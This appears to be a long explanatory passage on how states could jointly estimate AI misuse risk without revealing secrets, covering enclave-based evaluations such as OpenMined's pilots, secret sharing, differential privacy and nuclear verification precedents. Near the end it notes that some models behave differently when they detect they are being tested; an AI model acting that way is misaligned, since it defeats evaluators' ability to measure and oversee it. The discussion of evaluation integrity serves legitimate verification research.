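Suppose State A has written secret questions to measure how much an AI model would help an attacker, and a developer in State B has a new model. State A needs the model's score to estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If State A sends the developer its questions, the developer could train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer sends the model's weights to State A, State A could copy them. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and developers may have reason to keep the weights even from some of their own staff.

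With an enclave, the two sides can run the test without showing each other their secrets:

1. They agree on a program that gives the model the questions, marks its answers and outputs one score. Both sides read the code.
2. One side, or a third party, loads the program into an enclave on a machine it controls.
3. Each side asks for an *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware showing which program is running in the enclave, and checks that it is the program they agreed.
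4. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form and State A sends its questions in encrypted form. Each then gives the enclave the key to its own file.
5. The enclave unlocks both files and runs the test.
6. The enclave outputs the score, deletes everything else and shuts down.

The attestation is the most important step. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a signature that no other chip can make. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs a *hash* of the program, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one character of the code changes. Each side calculates the hash of the agreed program itself and checks that it matches the one the chip signed.

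*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two further checks. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can reuse an attestation issued before the program changed. The attestation also contains an encryption key that the enclave created when it started. Both sides encrypt their files with that key so that only this enclave can open them.

The hash has to cover the operating system as well as the test program. Otherwise an administrator could log in remotely and copy the questions while the unaltered test program ran. Anyone should also be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. If they could not, State A would know the software had not changed but would not know what it did.

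The developer may not want State A to read all of its code, because the way it runs the model can be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The approved functions do arithmetic and cannot send data out of the enclave. State A could hide its marking method in the same way. But this check would not show whether the developer had loaded its real model or a weaker one.

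The two sides should also limit what they can learn from the score. A score with ten decimal places could carry hidden information about the questions or the weights, so the program should round it. If the developer could repeat the test with slightly different models, it could use the changes in the score to work out what the questions reward. The agreement should therefore fix the number of runs.

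### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, has tried this kind of calculation with AI developers and government institutes. Its PySyft program lets each side submit its code, review the other side's code and approve the run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists OpenMined's early partners as Anthropic, AISI and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online.

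*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. No real secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but testing an old model on five rows of questions provides little information about s.

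*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, an AI evaluation organisation, supplied prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore.

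| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Anthropic and AISI | Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, a public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 with AMD's enclave technology, on Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 with Intel's enclave technology, on Google's cloud |
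| Published result | The test ran, in 28 minutes including approvals | The tests ran; no scores |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. This improves on the 2024 pilot, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal.

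Trask and colleagues concede in the 2026 report that the team could not run Gemini using only open-source components, so nobody could inspect or approve all of the code on AVERI's behalf. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google developed the model and owned the machine, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI may have been right to trust Google, but a rival state would not accept those terms for secret test questions.

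It is also unclear how well the method would work for the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) says such methods must become significantly more efficient before they are practical for leading systems. But Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, and they cite an Nvidia figure that puts the loss of computing speed below 5%. Both could be right, because the 2026 pilots used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between many chips could leak information about a model.

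Specialised AI chips make a large difference here. In one system whose enclave did not yet use them, speed and memory were significant obstacles for models above 20 billion parameters, according to slides from a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association.

The US government has also shown interest. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) announced a research agreement to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data, models or test questions confidential. It gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what CAISI might measure are effects on workers and productivity. The announcement contains no test results. Three months later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, so other governments might not see any test results from the agreement.

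In a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, OpenMined's software also let outside evaluators query a non-public training dataset without seeing it. A foreign institute could use this to check whether a developer had trained its model on the test questions, which would inflate the score and therefore the estimate of s.

### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

With an enclave, State A has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a person who reads State A's questions. If the manufacturer leaked its signing keys, someone could forge an attestation for a machine that copied every file. The lowest layer of the chip's software is also secret, so State A cannot inspect it.

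Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. That is reassuring in a test between two companies, since both suppliers would lose customers if anyone found out. It is much less reassuring for China in a test with the United States, because Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft are all American and one government might be able to pressure them all. Trask and colleagues add that the secret software is the same for every user, so an operator cannot use it to single out one victim. But an intelligence service could be satisfied with a weakness in every chip.

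A Chinese chip would only reverse the problem. The two states could run the test on each country's chip and compare the scores, which would make a false score easier to detect. But using both chips would also give two manufacturers a chance to steal the questions and the weights. Allies are in a better position, since a government that already keeps its secrets on American hardware takes on little extra risk by using an American enclave.

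The parties also have to trust whoever holds the machine. Enclaves are supposed to protect data even from whoever controls the computer, but in 2025 researchers with physical access defeated the protections in products from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, both of which OpenMined's pilots used, among the affected technologies.

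If the developer keeps the machine, its weights never leave its premises and only State A's questions are at risk. That is a good argument for this arrangement, because State A can write new questions but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. However, a developer that could break into the enclave could also fake a low score. The machine could instead be kept in a third country, in a guarded room that neither side can enter alone. The parties would again rely on guards, though the guards would not need to read anything.

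An outside security review would help, but it takes time and may not cover the chip. The consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI on private data. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September, and it excluded the platform based on AMD's enclave technology. States could reuse such a review for later tests, as long as nobody had changed the software since.

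### Adding up groups with secret sharing

Secret sharing avoids the problem of whose chip to trust, because each state can use its own computers. Suppose three allies, States X, Y and Z, know of 4, 7 and 3 groups. Each wants to know the total but will not reveal its own count.

They first agree to work *modulo* 101, so numbers start again at 0 after 100, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. State X splits its 4 into three pieces. It picks 50 and 30 at random, then chooses 25 so that the pieces add up to 105, which is 4 modulo 101. It keeps the 50 and privately sends the 30 to State Y and the 25 to State Z. The other two states split their numbers in the same way.

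| | Piece held by X | Piece held by Y | Piece held by Z | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From State X | 50 | 30 | 25 | 4 |
| From State Y | 60 | 20 | 28 | 7 |
| From State Z | 10 | 44 | 50 | 3 |
| Total modulo 101 | 19 | 94 | 2 | 14 |

Each state adds the three pieces it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers are 19, 94 and 2, which add to 115, or 14 modulo 101.

State Y has seen only one of State X's pieces, the 30, which was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 whatever State X's count was. Even unlimited computing power would not help State Y find State X's count of 4. But State Y can subtract its own 7 from the total of 14 and learn that the other two states know of 7 groups between them.

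The total still counts shared groups twice. If State X and State Y share two groups and no others overlap, the actual number is 12. If State Y's list includes all of State X's and State Z's groups, it is only 7.

In this case the overlap does not affect the decision about the 1% limit. Three lists of four or fewer groups would total at most 12, so a total of 14 means that at least one state knows of five or more. Five groups are enough to exceed the limit when the other inputs are at their highest. If the total had been 12 or less, the states would have had to compare names to be sure.

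Two parties can compare lists of names secretly using *private set intersection*, a family of methods for finding which entries the lists share, or only how many, without revealing the rest. These methods generally find only exact matches, so they would miss a group that one service lists by its leader's name and another by its website. A language model in an enclave might catch such cases. Google already runs one in an enclave to study how people use its Recorder app, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. However, nobody could easily check the model's matches without reading the lists.

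Secret sharing also gives no protection if only two states want a total. If State A has 20 groups and State B has 2, the total is 22, so State A can subtract its own 20 and learn State B's number. With three states, any two can learn the third's number by subtracting both of their own numbers from the total.

The same thing happens when two states multiply their secrets. If State A supplies N = 20 and State B supplies s = 5%, with c = 1 and b = 50%, the answer is 0.05 attacks a year, and State A can divide by the inputs it knows to recover the 5%. The two states should therefore compute only whether the result is above or below the limit. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. Their standard example is two millionaires who want to find out which is richer without revealing their wealth.

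The basic method also assumes that everyone follows the rules. Suppose State Z waits until the others have announced 19 and 94, then announces 93 instead of 2. The sum is 206, which is 4 modulo 101. This apparent total is the highest that stays under the limit, and the others cannot tell that State Z lowered it. Sealing all three announcements before anyone opens them would stop State Z from aiming for an exact total, but State Z could still lower the total by ten.

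### Banks and companies

Financial economists have considered a similar problem. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a way for banks to add up their exposures without an intermediary like the BIS hub. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result. When the banks add up the published results, the random numbers cancel out, leaving the total exposure.

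They demonstrated it on quarterly figures for property-linked loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from June 1986 to December 2010. The published figures for each bank looked like noise, but their sum matched the true total exactly. The method needs more than two banks and is extremely fast even with several thousand. Banks can also run it twice to calculate how concentrated a market is. The demonstration used public data, so no bank had to decide whether to trust the method with secret data.

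Abbe and colleagues expect banks to report honestly, because secrecy removes the main reason to hide a bad figure. That argument does not apply as well to states, because a high total could make State A pay for joint security even if nobody sees State A's count.

Companies later used a related method on real confidential data. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a system for measuring the cost of cyberattacks. Each company encrypts its figures, and the system adds them while they are still encrypted. Decrypting anything, including the total, requires every company to use its own key.

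MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven companies, with an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, contributed data on 50 security incidents. (A later paper by some of the same researchers puts the number of companies at six.) Failures to stop malware, block unauthorised network ports and manage security logs each cost the companies more than $1 million in total. Yet every company had reported that it blocked those ports. The companies may well have believed their reports, so a calculation using secret inputs can be wrong even when every participant is honest.

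*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes another use of the system, with 25 US companies that had combined revenue of more than $23 billion. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the companies had four incidents that each cost more than $5,000, with total losses of $580,000. That is 0.064 incidents per company per year at an average of $145,000 each, or an expected annual loss of $9,280 per company.

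A joint estimate needs the same kinds of number, a frequency and a size of harm, and no company had to show its records to the others. But the researchers could not see individual entries, so they could not clean the data in the usual way. If one state counted individual suspects where the others counted groups, nobody would notice from the total. The states would have to agree on exact definitions and check the format of each entry before encrypting the data.

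Reynolds and colleagues mention other uses of secret computation, including auctions in Denmark, the linking of private datasets in Estonia and a study of the gender pay gap. These examples are encouraging evidence that organisations will contribute data they would otherwise keep private. They are weaker evidence that rival governments would do the same, because governments have more to lose and may employ skilled codebreakers to attack the system.

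### What the answer gives away

Even a perfect secret calculation reveals its answer, and people can work backwards from that to the inputs. In the study of 25 companies, the system reported total losses of $580,000 and how many losses fell into each of several bands. Two companies had lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. Reynolds and colleagues subtracted the likely values of the two smaller losses from the total and estimated the largest at $450,000.

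One of the companies could have inferred more. If it knew that it was in the higher band and had lost $100,000, it could have worked out that the other company in that band lost between $430,000 and $475,000, even with the encryption working as designed.

Comparing totals over time can reveal even more. Suppose States X, Y and Z publish their total of 14, and a fourth state then joins. If the others have not changed their counts and the new total is 19, anyone can infer that the newcomer knows of 5 groups. A state that leaves reveals its number in the same way. The parties could avoid this by publishing only a yes or no, by letting several states join at once, or by adding noise.

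*Differential privacy* is a standard way to decide how much noise to add. At a privacy setting of 1, adding or removing one group can make any published figure at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. Smaller settings give more privacy. A common choice is Laplace noise, a random amount that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is

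standard deviation = √2 × (largest change to hide) ÷ (privacy setting)

This gives about 1.4 for hiding one group at a setting of 1. The states would publish 14 plus or minus a small random amount, and the published figure would be between 13 and 15 about 63% of the time. This protects an agency that has just found one more group and does not want that group to know it has been found.

Noise of this size does much less to protect a state's whole count. If the states add it separately to the totals of 14 and 19, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 2. Readers could not be sure that the newcomer knew of exactly 5 groups, but they could tell that the number was far below 20. To hide any count from 0 to 20, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 28, twice the total of 14. The published figure would then indicate four or fewer groups about 31% of the time,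 even though there were 14.

Small noise can also change a decision when the total is near the limit. If the true number is five, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 gives a figure that rounds to four or fewer about 30% of the time. The parties would then wrongly conclude that the risk was below 1% a year. To allow for this, they would have to treat figures slightly below the limit as if they were above it.

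The parties must also limit how often they publish. If they released the same total 100 times with fresh noise, readers could average the figures and cut the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14. No state should choose the noise alone, because that state could then subtract it from the published total. Each state could contribute a random part of the noise, or a program in an enclave could generate it.

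All of this is harder with few participants. *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, showed that SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual companies and that existing remedies were inadequate for small datasets. One of his proposals is to turn each number into yes-or-no questions and add randomness to the answers.

In a simple version, each state secretly tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully whether it knows of more than four groups, and on tails it gives a random answer. With thousands of participants, the random answers would largely average out. With only three states, the estimated number of true yeses would have a standard deviation of 1.5, even though the real number must be between 0 and 3. Magrefty's other proposal is to group similar values and publish a summary of each group. That is unlikely to help three states much either, because their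 counts may not be similar. For so few participants, one yes-or-no answer a year is probably better.

### Choosing a method

States that do not trust one another's hardware can also use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let the holder of a secret number prove a statement about it without revealing the number. The holder first publishes a *commitment*, a scrambled value that prevents the holder from changing the number later.

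In the secret-sharing example, each state could publish commitments to the pieces it sent out. State Z would then have to prove that the number it announced was the sum of the pieces it held. It could prove this for 2 but not for 93. The proof would show that State Z had added correctly, but not that it had reported every group it knew about.

| | Secure enclave | Secret sharing | Zero-knowledge proof |
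|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Close to normal on one chip | Very fast for sums, slow for calculations with many multiplications | Usually quick to check, but slow to produce for long calculations |
| Trust required | The chip's maker and whoever holds the machine | Enough parties follow the rules and do not pool their pieces | The mathematics and the software |
| Large AI models | Demonstrated on one chip, unproven for the largest models | Too slow so far for routine tests | Too slow so far for routine tests |
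| Best use in a joint estimate | Measuring s and b with secret questions and weights | Adding counts and applying the formula | Proving that each party calculated correctly |

The slow methods are hard to use on AI models because the models require so many multiplications. A model that uses 100 billion parameters does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word, or part of a word, it writes. With secret sharing, the parties can add numbers on their own, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Abbe and colleagues warn that, although sums are easy, general calculations at high precision may be too demanding to be practical. The formula for expected attacks has only four multiplications, so either method could compute it in moments.

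The parties can also combine cryptography with enclaves. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that uses both to add up users' data. Rival states could adapt this approach by splitting each count into two pieces and sending one to an enclave on an American chip and the other to an enclave on a Chinese chip. A government that broke into one enclave would find only random-looking numbers, so it would have to break into both to learn a count.

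This would work for N and for the final formula, but not for testing a large model, which has to run in one place at close to normal speed. For s and b, the United States and China would still have to either choose a chip that one of them distrusts or accept a figure from a test that only one of them ran.

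## Checking inputs that other states cannot see

A private calculation, whether it uses an enclave or secret sharing, gives a wrong answer if a state enters a wrong number. Suppose State B enters s = 0.5% when the correct value is 5%. The result is then a tenth of what it should be, and the parties may stop paying for joint security.

State B could have entered 0.5% through an honest error, for example if its marking software failed to recognise most of the model's correct answers. The figure could also be out of date, if State B's testers measured it on last year's model and never tested the new one. Or an official could have known the true figure was 5% and lied. The other states see the same number in all three cases, but they need a different check to detect each problem.

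| What went wrong | What could catch it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A second team that repeats the test; a comparison of both states' tests on a model they both have; an outside review of the method | A mistake that both teams make |
| Stale data | A test date and model version attached to the input, with an agreed expiry date | A new model that nobody has declared |
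| Deliberate falsehood | An inspector who compares the input with the original records; independent evidence | Forged records, or records the state never shows |

### Committing to an input in advance

A commitment stops a state from changing its figure once the figure becomes inconvenient. For N, it could work like this:

1. The states agree on a format, such as the name of the input, its value and the date.
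2. State A writes its entry, adds a long random string and calculates the hash of the whole text. The hash serves as a fingerprint.
3. State A publishes the hash and keeps the text secret.
4. The states run their private calculation.
5. Months later, State A shows the text to an agreed inspector, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

State A needs the random string because N can only be a whole number from 2 to 20. Without it, State B could hash all 19 possible entries and see which one matched.

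A matching hash proves that State A wrote the entry before the calculation and has not altered it since, but not that the entry was true. State A could also commit to 20 and then enter 4, unless the enclave or a zero-knowledge proof checks that the two numbers match. It could also refuse to open the commitment, so the parties should decide beforehand how to respond, for example by replacing the missing input with the top of its range.

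Commitments are more useful when they cover the evidence as well as the total. State A could commit separately to its file on each of the 20 groups and let the inspector choose five to open. If State A had invented four of the groups, the inspector would have about a 72% chance of opening at least one false file, but would still have to recognise it as false.

Opening files cannot reveal a group that State A left out, but State B's list provides a partial check. If State A hid 16 of its 20 groups at random, there would be only a 3% chance that both groups State B knows about were among the four declared. Otherwise the combined list would contain at least five groups, enough to exceed the limit. But State A would probably not choose at random, since it could declare the four best-known groups and hide the ones it thinks nobody else has found.

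### Warhead inspections that show only pass or fail

Opening a commitment shows the inspector the secret, which is often unacceptable in nuclear disarmament. A foreign inspector could measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a warhead, but the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurements, compares them with an agreed standard and shows only a green light for pass or red for fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002.

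The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that it turns green whatever is in the container. They can build several identical devices and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart, but the host will not let him take home the one that measured the warhead.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a method in which the equipment never records the secret. The host secretly loads each detector with a count that a real warhead would bring up to 10,000. If a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach one detector, the host loads it with 7,000. The inspector then sends neutrons through the warhead onto the detectors. If the warhead is real, every detector shows about 10,000, with a random scatter of about 100, so the readings reveal nothing about the design. If a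 fake let 3,500 neutrons through to that same detector, it would show about 10,500.

To stop the host from adjusting the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector compares the object under inspection with a reference warhead. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on which object. A set adjusted to hide a fake has a 50% chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, where it would give a wrong reading. After five rounds, a cheating host would have a 3% chance of escaping detection.

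The method shows that two objects match, so it fails if both are fake. The inspector could reduce this risk by taking the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

Matching is easier for AI models, because two copies of a model's weights have the same hash only if they are identical. An inspector could pick a random server from those handling customer requests and check that it runs the model State B tested. This would catch a state that had tested a weaker model than the one it deployed. The check would not work for an unreleased model, which has no customers.

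### An outside review of a classified estimate

A state can enter true inputs and still combine them badly. The US Department of Homeland Security let outsiders look for this kind of mistake in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, a classified document it completed in January 2006. It asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the department's results. It also criticised the models as needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support, and questioned how they represented terrorists' behaviour. A similar objection applies to the invented example, which keeps a at 0.1 attempts per group per year, although groups might try more often if they learned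 that a model's safeguards were weak.

The reviewers concluded that the government should discard the 2006 assessment. The department answered with a letter in May 2008 and a long technical reply, which included an attachment on the "alleged" mathematical errors. When the review came out in September, the department promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* to adopt the review's "credible, substantiated" recommendations. Most readers could not see the assessment, so they could not judge who was right about the mathematics.

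The case is still encouraging, because reviewers from outside the department severely criticised its work and published their conclusions. But the department commissioned the review and checked the draft for secrets before publication. The review also appeared more than two and a half years after the assessment, and an AI estimate would be badly out of date by then. Outsiders could check a published formula and code much sooner.

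### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

A sound method can also give misleading measurements if nobody has calibrated it for the place where it is used. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a *yield*, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they would respect the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

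Each country knew the yields of its own tests. To check the other's, it measured the seismic waves that reached distant stations, and converted their magnitude into a yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

US scientists derived A and B from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and the government classified the exact values it used. The correction was necessary because hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. A similar error had appeared in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

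Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a public version of the Nevada formula for large explosions:

log(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

For a Soviet test, the analyst first subtracts the site correction from the magnitude. With a magnitude of 6.1 and a correction of 0.2, the base-10 logarithm of the yield is 1.25 × 5.9 − 4.95 = 2.425, so the estimated yield is about 266 kilotons. The table shows how other corrections change the yield estimate.

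| Site correction | Where it comes from | Inferred yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Nevada formula as it stands | 473 kilotons |
| 0.2 | The US government's choice in 1977 | 266 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for the Kazakh site | 130 kilotons |

The same signal could indicate a test far above the limit or one well below it. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes a later formula for the Kazakh site that gives a yield of about 158 kilotons, which is too close to the limit to prove a violation.

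The government had chosen a low correction on purpose. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an official scientific panel agreed in 1977 that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made a missed violation less likely but a false accusation more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The parties in the invented example face the same trade-off when they set every unknown input to its highest value.

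Random error added to the confusion, because about half of the measurements of a test at exactly 150 kilotons will come out higher. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. The two countries had partly allowed for this by agreeing to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

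Scientists could reduce random error by combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. If each method is accurate to within a factor of two and their errors are independent, averaging three of them narrows this to a factor of about 1.5. But averaging cannot remove an error that affects every measurement in the same direction, such as a wrong site correction. To correct such an error, the United States needed to know the true yields of some Soviet tests.

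The treaty provided for an exchange of this data, but only after ratification. Senators had declined to ratify it partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, and the lack of this data contributed to that doubt.

Even after an exchange of data, the treaty provided no independent way to check the yields. If the Soviet Union had understated the yields of its calibration tests by a quarter, a later 200-kiloton test would have looked like a 150-kiloton one.

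The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data in June 1988 and held the Joint Verification Experiment later that year. Each let the other come to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists worked out the yield from how quickly it shortened.

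CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a measurement of 140 kilotons from Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable. American officials said the yield was clearly below the limit. The CORRTEX readings were consistent with that, given the method's stated error of about 30%. But CORRTEX was meant to settle accusations of cheating, and its readings appeared to show that the United States, which had invented it, had exceeded the limit.

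In February 1990 the US government softened its accusation, saying that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The treaty took effect that December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes to the success of the experiments.

Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics. They argue that the long delay mainly reflected a dispute within the US government over whether to limit testing at all, and that the agencies judging whether a treaty could be verified opposed further limits. Both favoured a complete test ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account is not independent of that study. But later evidence supports their technical case. Ringdal (1989) compared recordings made in Norway with Soviet yield figures and found that one type of seismic wave could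 give very accurate yield estimates.

### Calibrating secret AI tests on an open-weight model

States could calibrate their secret AI tests in a similar way. Each would run its own test on the same open-weight model, and they would then compare scores without revealing their questions. This is much easier than arranging a nuclear explosion, because the states can compare hashes to confirm that their copies of the model are identical and can repeat the test as often as they like.

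Suppose State A's test gives s = 1% for the open-weight model and State B's gives 2%. State B reports 5% for a closed model that State A cannot examine. If State B's test always gives twice the value of State A's, State A's test would have given 2.5% for the closed model. With N = 20, c = 1 and b = 50%, that means 0.025 attacks a year instead of 0.05. Both figures are above the limit, so the parties can agree to pay without settling which test is right.

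They would need enough data to be sure that the tests differ in difficulty. If each state made 1,000 attempts, these scores would mean 10 and 20 successes. Two equally hard tests would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. With 10,000 attempts each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference in scores.

The states should also compare scores on several open-weight models, from weak to strong, because the ratio between the tests could change as models improve. They would still have to extrapolate to the best closed models, which are more capable. US officials extrapolated in a similar way when they claimed that CORRTEX would be accurate at Soviet sites. Their claim depended on the rock there being like the rock in earlier American tests, a condition they often left out in public.

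Real joint tests have not gone this far, and no rival states appear to have published a comparison of secret tests for dangerous capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1988 experiment as a precedent for cooperation between rivals, but its example of joint testing is an exercise by the American and British institutes, whose countries are allies. In November 2024, those two institutes and Singapore's led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, none of which requires secret questions.

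Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. They warn that testing models for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers could leak sensitive information. States might therefore begin by testing an older model for a less sensitive skill.

The comparison with nuclear tests is weakest on access. Seismic waves from a Soviet explosion reached foreign stations without Soviet cooperation, so the United States could use a calibrated formula to check every later test of that size itself. A closed model emits no such signal, so State A would know how to interpret State B's score but would still have to trust State B to report it accurately.

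State B could test the open-weight model properly but put little effort into testing the closed one, and calibration would not expose this. To make this harder to do, State B could commit to its test program before the states choose the open-weight model, then run the same program on both models in an enclave. State A would still need assurance that State B had loaded the right closed model, such as a hash that an inspector had matched to the model on a server in use.

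An explosion also has one yield, which scientists can measure on site, whereas s depends on who is attacking, how long they have and what other tools they use. The closest equivalent to the CORRTEX cable would be a controlled trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task, with and without the model. Such trials are slow, and volunteers may behave very differently from terrorists. If both states' tests have the same flaw, their scores could match and still be wrong.

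Finally, the rock beneath Kazakhstan stayed the same, so a correction measured in 1988 could also help reinterpret nuclear tests from 1976. AI models change within months, so states would have to repeat the calibration for each important new generation. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

States should also agree on how to convert each other's scores before anyone reports a result for a closed model. In 1977 the American panel chose its site correction after the government had protested to Moscow about apparent violations, which made it harder to treat the choice as purely technical.
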